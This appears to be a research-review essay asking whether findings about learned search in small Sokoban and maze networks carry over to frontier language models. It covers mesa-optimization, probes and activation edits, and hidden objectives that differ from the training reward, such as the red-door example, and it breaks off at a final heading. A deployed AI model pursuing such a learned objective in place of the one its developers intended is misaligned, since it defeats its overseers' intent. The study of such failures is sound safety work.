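# Do findings about learned search in small networks carry over to frontier language models?

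## Learned search and the question of carrying results over to large models

Learned search is a procedure that a neural network acquires in training, in which it generates several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and selects among them. Chess programs have searched for decades using procedures that people wrote by hand. Training a network, by contrast, adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs score well, and nobody specifies what procedure the weights should carry out. To find out whether a network searches, researchers therefore have to examine its internal computations.

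Researchers have mostly looked for learned search in small networks trained from scratch on one narrow, fully specified task, such as solving a maze or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In some of these networks, they have found computation that resembles planning. Safety researchers are most concerned about frontier language models, the most capable current models, which are trained on very large bodies of text and then trained further, partly by reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether a finding about a Sokoban network is evidence about a frontier language model, partly because words like "plan" and "search" are used loosely.

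### One left turn, four explanations

For example, suppose a trained network controls a marker in a small maze. The marker is at a junction, and the exit is three squares to the right and four up. The right-hand corridor leads toward the exit but ends at a wall after three squares. The left-hand corridor runs one square left, four up and four right to the exit. The network correctly moves the marker left.

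A network's move alone reveals little about how the network produced it. Sion points out in *Before the Choice* (2026) that a left turn at a junction can come from weighing two paths, from a stored response or from a local rule, and an observer who sees only the turn cannot tell which.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that maps features of the current position directly to an action. If open corridors in the training mazes tended to bend early, a network could learn the rule "take the corridor that bends sooner" and turn left here without representing any later square. A plan is a sequence of future actions, in this case the nine moves to the exit. A network can have a plan without working it out, because the weights may store the answer if this maze came up often enough in training.

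Look-ahead means representing future steps along a line of action and using them to choose the present step. A network doing this would compute where the marker stands after one move, then after two, and so on until it reaches the exit, and would turn left because that line leads there. Look-ahead requires following only one line, whereas to search, the network has to trace both corridors, determine that one is closed and the other open, and choose its move by comparing them.

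Changing the maze distinguishes these possibilities. Suppose the left-hand corridor is now blocked at its seventh square and the right-hand one extends to the exit. The heuristic still sends the marker left, and so does a stored plan triggered by the sight of the junction. Look-ahead down the left-hand corridor reaches the new wall, which is a reason not to go left, but at a junction with three corridors it would not determine which of the other two to take. Search finds the exit on the right. Mazes suit this test because it is hard to tell early on whether a path leads to the exit, as the draft notes *Searching for Search (old)* point out. On a hill with a single peak, stepping upward always works, so exploring alternatives gains almost nothing.

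Real cases are less clear-cut. A chess grandmaster with one second per move probably runs no tree search, but chooses moves using habits developed through years of slower search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay on search inside networks, predicts that current networks work in roughly this way. Search also doesn't have to be over complete routes. NicholasKees and janus (2022) note in *Searching for Search* that people often search over constraints. For example, someone who sees that every route must pass through a gap can look for a way to reach the gap. An experiment designed to detect only lists of candidate routes would miss this kind of search.

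Papers also define planning and search differently. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reserves "search" for a process that generates multiple complete or partial plans and selects the one with the highest predicted value. A network that repeatedly repairs a single plan could therefore count as planning but not as search.

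### Why safety researchers care

Much of the interest in learned search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The definition concerns internal structure, not behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and nothing inside the cap compares ways of holding water in.

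Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches over weights. When the trained network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". Training scores the network using the base objective, while the network's own search scores its options using the mesa-objective. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training.

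Hubinger and colleagues used another maze as their illustration. An agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the trained agent may navigate reliably to the red objects, whereas a bundle of heuristics might wander aimlessly. The worry is that a search procedure with the wrong objective stays competent in new conditions, where it pursues something other than the intended goal. Their second concern was that a system might start optimizing powerfully when its programmers never intended it to optimize at all. They also granted that it was unclear whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective, so whether a network performs search does not settle whether it is dangerous.

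When would training produce such a network? Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so search would be wasted on it. Mazes vary, and a general procedure for finding a path takes less room than a list of turns for every maze. Hubinger and colleagues put the trade-off in a formula. Suppose an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training has a budget $P$ of optimization, and building a network that can do $x$ units of optimization for itself costs $f(x)$ of that budget. Training then does best at

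$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

Effort put into ready-made heuristics is divided among all $N$ situations, while the network's own search applies in full to whichever situation comes up. An extra unit of search is therefore worthwhile if it takes fewer than $N$ units of effort to build, so varied environments favor search. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It also does not address whether training, which improves weights in small steps, can produce such a network.

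### How the networks compute and learn

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, weighted by relevance, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's list separately. The numbers at any point in the network are called activations. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and a language model makes one for each token it writes.

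Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. NicholasKees and janus stress that this puts a hard limit on serial depth, the number of sequential steps a model can compute before producing an output. A recurrent network feeds its activations back in and reuses the same weights, so it needs to learn a step such as "extend the path by one square" only once and can repeat it many times. A looped model does the same with a stack of layers, running it repeatedly with the same weights.

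An ordinary transformer can also gain serial steps by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. Each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so the model can build on its earlier results. A language model could therefore carry out search in the text it writes or entirely in its activations. Planning entirely in the activations is called latent planning.

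Language models are trained in phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. It always receives the correct preceding text, never its own output, which is called teacher forcing. In outcome reinforcement learning, the model produces a whole attempt at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and the reward depends only on whether the final result is right.

### Reading a network and changing it

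A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. The usual probe is linear. For each possible answer $k$, it computes a score $w_k \cdot g$ from the activations $g$ and a learned list of weights $w_k$, then picks the answer with the highest score. A plan probe predicts future actions or words. In the maze, it might use the activations at the junction to predict the fourth move. Because a probe can also solve the puzzle itself, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw puzzle board. Only the margin by which probes trained on activations outperform these comparison probes counts as evidence that the network has done the computation.

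Even when a probe succeeds by a wide margin, it shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it, because later layers may ignore what the probe picks up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge the same caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a probe recovered the correct answer on 74% of the trials where the language model had just given a wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, some final-layer activations revealed the count clearly but had no effect on the output, while some middle-layer activations changed the output although probes could read little from them.

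*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true-or-false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-size language model, into component features. It compared the features the probe weighted most with those the model's answers were most sensitive to, and the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe therefore picked up some features that affected the model's answers, but most of the features it relied on had little effect.

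Search largely involves considering options and rejecting them, and rejected options are especially hard to probe for. If a maze has two corridors, a probe that can tell which one the network chose can identify the other by elimination, even if the network never represented it. Sion ran into this problem when probing a language model for paths not taken. With matched pairs of environments that ruled out one such shortcut, the probe scored 0.521, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe therefore failed to find the information, though the model may still have had it.

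To test for use, researchers change the activations and observe whether behavior changes as their hypothesis predicts. Such causal interventions include patching (copying in activations from a run on a different input), ablation (removing some) and steering (pushing them in a chosen direction). Taufeeque and colleagues build the requirement into a definition. A network causally represents a plan if a simple probe can read the future actions from its state, and if editing that state changes the actions to match the probe's new reading. Their edit is the smallest one that lifts the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$. For activations $h$ and probe direction $p$,

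$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p).$$

In the maze, one would edit the activations until the probe read "right" and watch where the marker went. Good probes can fail this test. One of their probes, for the player's own path in Sokoban, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 72 out of 100, yet edits along the probe's direction redirected the player only 7% of the time. Interventions also have weaknesses. NicholasKees and janus point out that features depend on one another, so an edit meant to change one belief-like variable may damage several, and the resulting behavior then shows little about the original hypothesis.

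### From one network to another

A finding that passes all these tests in a Sokoban network may not hold for systems outside the study. The degree to which it does is its external validity. Puzzle networks differ from frontier language models in data, scale, architecture and training objective. The companies with the strongest models publish few details about them, so the figures for large models have to come from those with downloadable weights.

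The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues learned from 900,000 computer-generated levels, all with the same rules, four boxes and four targets. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of varied material and that its makers estimate is three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. The gap in size is also large. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* called Kimi K3 by far the biggest open-weight model at its release in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about two million times as many as the Sokoban network's 1.29 million.

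The architectures differ in how they arrange their serial steps. The Sokoban network has three recurrent layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its state over to the next move. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and a token passes through each one once. The training objectives also differ. The Sokoban network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 points per step, so all its training pushed it toward solving levels quickly. DeepSeek-V4 learned first to predict text, then to imitate good examples, and then to earn rewards in areas such as mathematics and coding.

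A Sokoban network and a frontier model differ in all four ways at once, so comparing them directly cannot show which difference matters. This is the reason to experiment on intermediate systems, chiefly small or mid-size pretrained language models that are then trained on outcome rewards.

Researchers hold three views on whether these findings carry over to large language models. The first is that they do, because training that rewards planning ahead tends to build similar machinery in small and large networks. The second is that they do not, because a language model's data, architecture and objective lead it to a different and messier solution. The third is that only some kinds of conclusion carry over. Studying a network trained on a puzzle such as Sokoban can prove that ordinary training can produce an internal plan, and can test the tools for finding one, but it does not show that any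 particular language model contains such a plan.

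## What was found inside networks trained on Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of learned search comes from networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player on a walled grid has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard computer-generated levels have a playable area of eight by eight squares.

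In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan in such puzzles without built-in planning machinery. Their training was model-free, meaning the network had no component designed to predict how the board changes after a move. It also had no built-in search procedure. The network took the board as input, chose a move and received rewards.

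Their best all-round design was DRC(3,3), short for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". It has three convolutional recurrent layers, which run three times per move. Each layer keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square of the board. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbors using a small table of weights called a kernel, which is the same for every square. Information therefore spreads about one square per layer, apart from a shortcut that broadcasts summaries across the whole grid.

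### Signs of planning in behavior

Guez and colleagues used the network's behavior to judge whether it was planning. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar levels, learn from relatively little data and perform better with more time to compute.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set. Two designs with built-in planning structure solved 84% and 56%. When DRC(3,3) trained on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version, with one layer applied once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. DRC(3,3) also handled levels with seven boxes after training on four, with a loss of only 3.5%.

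To test whether extra thinking time helps, Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing on the unchanged board. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of DRC(3,3) and measured a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps, with a slight decline beyond 16.

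A network that only looked up a stored response to each board would gain nothing from a few more rounds of computation before moving. But a complicated set of heuristics might, so Bush and colleagues then examined the network's internals.

### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network built on a grid would also plan on one. They defined two labels for every square. One gives the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". They then trained linear probes to predict each square's labels from only the 32 numbers that a layer holds at that square.

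For box pushes, the probes on the second layer reached F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 in all four directions. Comparison probes trained on the raw board reached only about 0.4, even when they were also given the eight neighboring squares. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a timed list of moves, such as "left in one step, up in two". Probes for that list did only modestly better than probes on the raw board. The plan therefore looks much more like a map of squares marked with push directions than a timed list.

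Reading the arrows after each round of computation shows how the plan forms. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at once, until they meet. Some then change. In one level, the early plan sent two boxes to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. A few rounds later, the arrows led the other box elsewhere. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route during play, the network planned a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route.

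These are selected examples, but a set of hand-made levels provided a quantitative test. In each level, one box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half the levels with no thinking time when the corridors were two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when they were 14 squares long. This fits the idea that the network has to build a route backward from the far end, a few squares at a time, before the route can affect its first move.

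To check that the arrows matter, Bush and colleagues edited them. If $g_{x,y}$ is the list of activations at a square and $w_k$ is the probe's direction for label $k$, the edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long way round for the player, then edited the network's activations to mark the short way as "never" and place one arrow at the start of the long way. Depending on the layer, the player took the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% when the edit used random directions of similar size. Edits meant to send a box the long way worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. In another 200 levels, all of which the network failed without thinking time, similar edits supplied the missing part of the plan and enabled it to solve some of them.

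The map appears early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The more accurately the plan could be read from a copy's activations, the more that copy tended to gain from thinking time. Both could rise because the network was improving overall, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits.

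### Fifty steps ahead, and walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to a level in the easiest set takes 30 steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested edits on ordinary hard levels, which weren't designed to offer a convenient alternative route. Changing the arrow under a box changed the push as intended 49% of the time. Many edits failed because they would have left the box stuck against a wall. When they instead tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

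Their most surprising finding was that the player sometimes walks in a small loop, touching no box and returning to where it started, even though training penalizes every step. These loops seem to give the network time to finish its plan before it makes a push that it cannot undo. On the medium levels, the researchers recorded 13,702 loops, most of which began within the first five steps. The plan was worse than usual when a loop started, and it improved about 60% faster per step during loops than at comparable moments outside them.

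Two experiments support this explanation. Forcing the network to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As they reduced this penalty, standing still replaced more of the walking in loops, while the total number of steps spent on both stayed roughly constant. Networks trained on rewards alone had therefore learned to get more computation when a level required it. Some loops remained even with thinking time, and some of these may be accidental.

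### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of how the network forms its plan down to individual weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many hold the plan directly. Each of these "path channels" mostly stands for one direction, although some combine several. A strong value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network can therefore plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times, by keeping the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

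Of the 96 channels, 59 hold paths for boxes, for the player or for both. The other 37 hold the immediate next move, the positions of targets and other objects, or nothing that Taufeeque and colleagues could identify. To test this division, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier computation and let the network recompute it from the current board alone. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

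Editing the box channels also forced a different move 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than editing with the earlier box probe (82.5%). For the player's own path, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and editing with the probe worked 20.7% of the time. The probes had mixed path channels with others that only correlate with the plan. The player's channels score lower than the box channels because they affect the move only when the player is not pushing a box. Edits to the channels for the immediate next move worked about 99% of the time, but this is little evidence of planning because those channels sit just before the output.

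A plan begins when kernels that respond to the image of the board place short segments of path at each box, pointing away from it, and at each target, pointing toward it. Other kernels then extend the segments. In a "box right" channel, a forward kernel copies a strong value one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Turns are produced by kernels that pass a value from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker, so a route continues straight until something stops it.

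Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it. This erases the steps that led to the obstacle and lets an alternative route grow. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one stays active.

### One path worked by hand

Suppose that part of a level is laid out like a telephone keypad:

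| 1 (box) | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (wall) | 6 (wall) |
| 7 | 8 | 9 (target) |

There is another wall to the right of square 3, and the player can walk freely above and to the left of the keypad. The box can go right along the top row, which is a dead end, or down the left side and then right to the target. The mechanism described next is simplified, and its values are invented.

At first, the kernels that respond to the image activate "right" and "down" equally on square 1, where the box is. They also activate "right" on square 8, because pushing the box right from there puts it on the target.

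In the next round, the forward kernels copy "right" from square 1 to square 2 and "down" from square 1 to square 4. The backward kernel copies "right" from square 8 to square 7. The two ends of the lower route are now next to each other. A turning kernel joins "down" on square 4 to "right" on square 7, completing the chain: down from 1, down from 4, right from 7, right from 8.

Meanwhile, the upper route has reached square 3. Walls block a box there from moving right or down, so they contribute negative values. These values spread back through square 2 to square 1, where they weaken "right".

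Suppose "down" on square 1 is now at 0.9 and "right" is at 0.4, and each loses half of the other's value. "Down" becomes $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, while "right" becomes $0.4 - 0.45 = -0.05$ and switches off. If both routes had been open, the two values would have been nearly equal, and a small bias in the kernels would have decided between them. In a level with two open routes in *Path Channels*, the competition ended during the network's second step.

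The box now has a route, but the player still has to get behind the box. To push it down from square 1, the player must stand one square above, so a player channel copies the box's "down" shifted up by one square. Other kernels extend a walking route to that spot. Another set of channels selects the part of the route at the player's current square and passes it on as the next move. After each push, the new image of the board cancels the arrow the player just followed.

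### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether negative values from walls cause the backtracking. In a large level where a route growing back from the target ran into a dead end, they forced the values at the wall to be positive. The network stopped backtracking and drew a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is partly expected, since negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions. In a separate test, they removed the kernels through which two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

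Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. In the main network, this competition emerged within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. All five networks shared one architecture and one game, so their agreement is weak evidence about what other designs would learn. However, Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a DRC network that played a small version of Pac-Man.

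A good account of a mechanism should also allow researchers to repair it. The network trained only on 10 by 10 grids, including the outer walls. To run it on a 40 by 40 level, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage, which accepts only the original grid size, with a simpler one. The network failed at first because path values faded after 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the kernels that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2, without retraining, the network solved the level. The main text of *Path Channels* gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows a network with that setting stuck in a loop. Multiplying all the weights, or only those of the path channels, worked less well.

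The account still does not explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

### Is there an explicit objective?

These experiments show that ordinary reward training produced a plan that guides behavior and a method of backtracking. They also reveal part of a transition model, a representation of how each action changes the board. The extension kernels encode where a push moves a box, and the negative values mark impossible pushes.

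At first it was less clear whether this is search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, because they had found neither simultaneous plans nor any representation of a plan's value. *Path Channels* then showed that two routes for one box can be active together and that the network selects between them. That fits the definition of learned search, although the evaluation is crude. The network compares the strength of two directions on a square, and nobody has found a place where it computes a score for a whole plan.

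Taufeeque and colleagues now call the network a mesa-optimizer, which in Hubinger and colleagues' sense also requires an explicitly represented objective. They argue that path values behave like estimates of how good an action is. Targets contribute positive values and walls contribute negative ones, both spread along the route, and the network selects the route with the higher value.

These values also differ from the training reward, which penalizes every step. A correct estimate of that reward would be lower for a longer route, but the path values do not reflect length. The network usually chooses the shorter route, but only because that route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three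 squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one.

This is good evidence that the network learned a preference that departs from the reward, harmlessly in this case, but weaker evidence that it explicitly represents an objective. The preference for finished routes comes from the speed at which kernels extend paths, and the tendency to send boxes to targets comes from the kernels that start segments there. Bush and colleagues found that the network draws routes from boxes to targets even on boards with no player, where nothing can move. Either a search for ways to achieve a goal or a fixed routine for joining boxes to targets would produce these routes.

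One way to separate these possibilities would be to change the goal so that the network plans equally well toward a different destination. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to this in the 2024 study, when they used a probe to edit which target the network would fill next. At best, the edits worked 13% of the time. The successful edits changed routes and single moves, but the boxes were still headed for targets.

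## The case that the findings carry over

The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone, whether or not it has an explicit objective. On the first view, there is good reason, largely independent of Sokoban, to expect frontier language models to learn something similar. The argument has four premises and a conclusion, drawn from forum essays, project plans and research papers. Most of their writers defend only some of the steps.

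| Step | Claim | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search works in cases that memorized responses cannot cover. | Performance on puzzles unlike those in training |
| 2 | Training on varied problems with delayed reward therefore favors search. | Comparisons between training objectives and between kinds of training data |
| 3 | Ordinary training can produce search in a network with no built-in planner. | Sokoban, chess and Go networks, and small transformers trained on mazes and graphs |
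| 4 | Frontier models now receive training of this kind. | Developers' descriptions of how they train their models |
| Conclusion | Frontier models have probably acquired search, or will. | Plan probes in language models, studies of written reasoning, limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute, and small pretrained models trained on outcome rewards |

### Pressure to generalize

Memorizing answers stops working when problems rarely repeat. A six-by-six grid allows about 33 trillion mazes in which exactly one route connects any two squares. If a network stored the solutions to a billion of them, almost none of the mazes it was given would be among those. Being able to search would let it solve mazes without any stored solutions.

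johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argued that training should tend to produce general-purpose search, meaning a process that accepts a goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it. One of the examples is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. The person's calendar is tight, so they find a free slot first and then pick whichever store is nearby, without ever listing whole trips and comparing them. Most of what they know about stores and traffic would also help with other errands. A system that pursues many goals in one environment can reuse its knowledge in the same way.

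Heuristics can also come from a general procedure. One such procedure is relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier version and uses the answer as a guide. Suppose a maze's exit is three squares to the right and four up. Ignoring the walls, it is seven moves away. A*, a standard hand-written search algorithm, always extends the partial path with the lowest value of

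$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the number of moves so far and $h$ is an estimate of the moves remaining, such as that seven. Relaxation supplies estimates in many other domains too, so a network that learned it would not need a separate set of heuristics for each one.

Thane Ruthenis argued that the environment also favors search, in a comment that johnswentworth called "very good and important". Agents often face problems for which they could not have memorized even a nearly correct response, and if failure is fatal, this creates "a direct pressure" toward generality. Ruthenis thought machine learning already did something similar by not repeating training examples. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, called it "nearly tautological" to expect general search in sufficiently trained systems, because training explores a space of programs that includes search programs. But that space also includes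 every other useful program, so we can't infer from this which one training will find.

Ivan Vendrov had previously argued that training does not select for inner search. Relaxation made him substantially more inclined to expect something like A*, but he thought the bias would be even stronger in recurrent networks, and transformers are not recurrent. He also rejected a popular argument that training prefers search because a search program is shorter than the list of answers it replaces. In his view, the usual penalty on large weights favors small weights, not short programs. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics hinting that the two might be nearly equivalent, but they did not settle the point.

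Delayed reward matters because a rule that picks the nearest gain fails when an early move can ruin the outcome much later. *Searching for Search (old)* adds the condition that a little search should already be noticeably better than none. Chess meets this condition, since looking even one move ahead helps. This partly explains how training could build a search procedure in small steps, because each partial version would already improve results.

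The Sokoban network offers some support for this part of the argument. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that search algorithms generalize "very well to novel problem instances", given enough compute. With a new output stage that allowed other grid sizes, the network solved 221 of 486 levels from outside collections that fit its original grid, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upward, regardless of thinking time. Late in training, extra thinking time became less useful on medium levels and more useful on hard ones, perhaps because the network had learned better heuristics for the medium ones. If so, varied training favors search only on problems that heuristics don't handle well.

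### Mazes as a test bed

In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a program that brings people together for safety research projects, began training small transformers on mazes to study search. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) explained that mazes and their solutions are already well understood. This makes search easier to identify in the small transformers than in a pretrained language model, and the experiments need far less computing power.

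In their maze experiments, tilmanr and colleagues kept the set-up close to language modeling. The transformer receives a maze as a text list of connected squares, followed by a start and a target, and then predicts the route one token at a time. A wall is a connection missing from the list. Nothing prevents the model from writing a route that goes through walls, so it has to learn the rules from examples. The researchers compared this to language models, which also learn grammar and acceptable behavior from examples, without enforcement.

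Michael Ivanitskiy, who led the project, had earlier tried to find search in a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games, but this proved too ambitious. His project plan, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, explains why mazes appealed to him. If two branches at the first fork both look plausible and the model reliably takes the right one, it must in some sense have solved the whole maze before writing its first step. He also planned to train models of several sizes on mazes of several sizes and look for scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size and its ability to search. With such a law, he could have extrapolated directly from toy models to larger ones.

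A network can solve a maze in advance without comparing routes, though. In a maze without loops, it can mark every square with only one open neighbor as a dead end, except for the start and the target. It then ignores those squares, marks any new dead ends, and repeats until only the route is left. The research organization FAR AI trained a recurrent network that learned a method of this kind, in the small project that later led to its Sokoban work. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls the network technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two points, but "not very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers" because its range of goals is so narrow.

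The maze team's own definition of search was also loose. It required the model to explicitly consider potential future steps when choosing the next one, so looking ahead along a single path would meet the definition.

Their main behavioral test was whether the model generalized to mazes that were larger, contained loops or had no walls. They expected a model that searches to do better on these than one that relies on heuristics. For comparison, they defined a baseline solver that respects walls, never turns back and picks at random at each fork. On a route with five two-way forks, this solver would succeed one time in 32.

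tilmanr and colleagues were careful about what they expected to find. They thought it "fairly plausible" that the models would learn no systematic search at all. If a model did search, and they could explain how, they wrote that this "would have implications for how the behavior of LLMs can be controlled". They considered a model that merely memorized mazes uninteresting, partly because memorization is "simply not true of LLMs". Ivanitskiy wrote that if transformers proved incapable of search, this would be "really good news", because it would buy some time.

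*Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* reports that the models learned to represent the maze's layout in a form that linear probes can read, and that this representation appeared together with a sharp improvement in generalization. A search procedure would need such a representation, but a good set of heuristics could use one too.

### Where a wrong goal would come from

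The 2023 post originally suggested that a system exploring future states might identify "alternative objectives" that seemed at least as rewarding as the intended one. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who comments as TurnTrout, objected that this was unclear. He asked whether the "system" was the network or the training process, whether the network represented these objectives internally, and who was supposed to want the intended outcome.

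Can Rager, who worked on *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, agreed with Turner that the wording was unclear. He explained that training might produce a transformer with an objective that scores equally well in training but does not generalize. For example, if the target was always in the top right corner during training, the model might learn to go to that corner. The team then reworded the paragraph.

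Turner's objection distinguishes the network's search for routes to a target from the training that determines what the network treats as the target. Evidence that a language model searches would therefore not show that it has the wrong goal.

A later commenter, megasilverfist, pointed to a similar ambiguity in the team's own data. The training mazes had only one route between any two squares, so a model would score the same whether it learned to find any route or the shortest one. The commenter expected the model to learn a procedure that found the shortest route in these mazes but not in other kinds. The team had already planned to test its models on mazes with several routes.

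Ivanitskiy's plan included a more direct test of goals. Each square would carry a label, and the training routes would lead to the nearest square with a label from a secret set. The researchers would then change the mix of labels and see which squares the model's routes led to.

### What search in a transformer might look like

The maze project grew out of work at the AI safety company Conjecture, where NicholasKees and janus wrote their essay on learned search. They called it a collection of "thoughts and confusions" and gave reasons for and against expecting transformers to search.

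One way to measure search is by how much it narrows the options. Picking one solution out of $2^N$ candidates takes $N$ bits of optimization, so picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten. Comparing routes is only one way to get those bits. If a model identifies a gap that every successful route goes through, and only 64 routes go through it, the model has gained four of the ten bits before comparing any routes.

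Compression can also supply bits. Chess masters remember positions from real games well because they treat groups of pieces as single units, and this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network that searched over such units would have far fewer candidates to consider.

NicholasKees and janus expected general-purpose search to be retargetable, meaning that it takes its goal as an input instead of having one built in. Even a network with one overall goal could benefit from this if it breaks problems into parts, because each part has its own smaller goal. Safety researchers hope to find the search procedure because they might be able to read or replace the goal if it sits in a separate component.

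Because a transformer cannot reuse its layers within a forward pass, it would have to learn a separate copy of its evaluation for each stage of a search. But transformers tend to form a candidate answer in early layers and refine it in later ones. NicholasKees and janus suggested that a model might use its first guess to identify constraints, use those constraints to improve the guess, and keep alternating between the two. They also acknowledged that transformers might use only "a giant bag of heuristics". *Searching for Searching for Search*, a draft essay published in 2024, called the whole line of research so "conceptually fraught" that it may not be worth pursuing.

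Later experiments showed that a small transformer can learn one kind of search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025) describes models that had to determine how points in a graph connect. With the right training data, they learned to record, for each point, which other points lie within a certain number of steps. Each layer extends these records for all points at once. If a layer can double the distance covered, ten layers are enough for about a thousand steps, so a transformer can partly make up for its lack of repeated layers by working in parallel.

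The same experiments also count against expecting frontier models to search. As the graphs grew, the models had more trouble learning the task, and *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that making the models larger did not help. If search came with scale alone, we would expect the larger models to do better. However, these were small models trained on one task, so the result does not rule out search in a frontier model.

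### From puzzle rewards to language models

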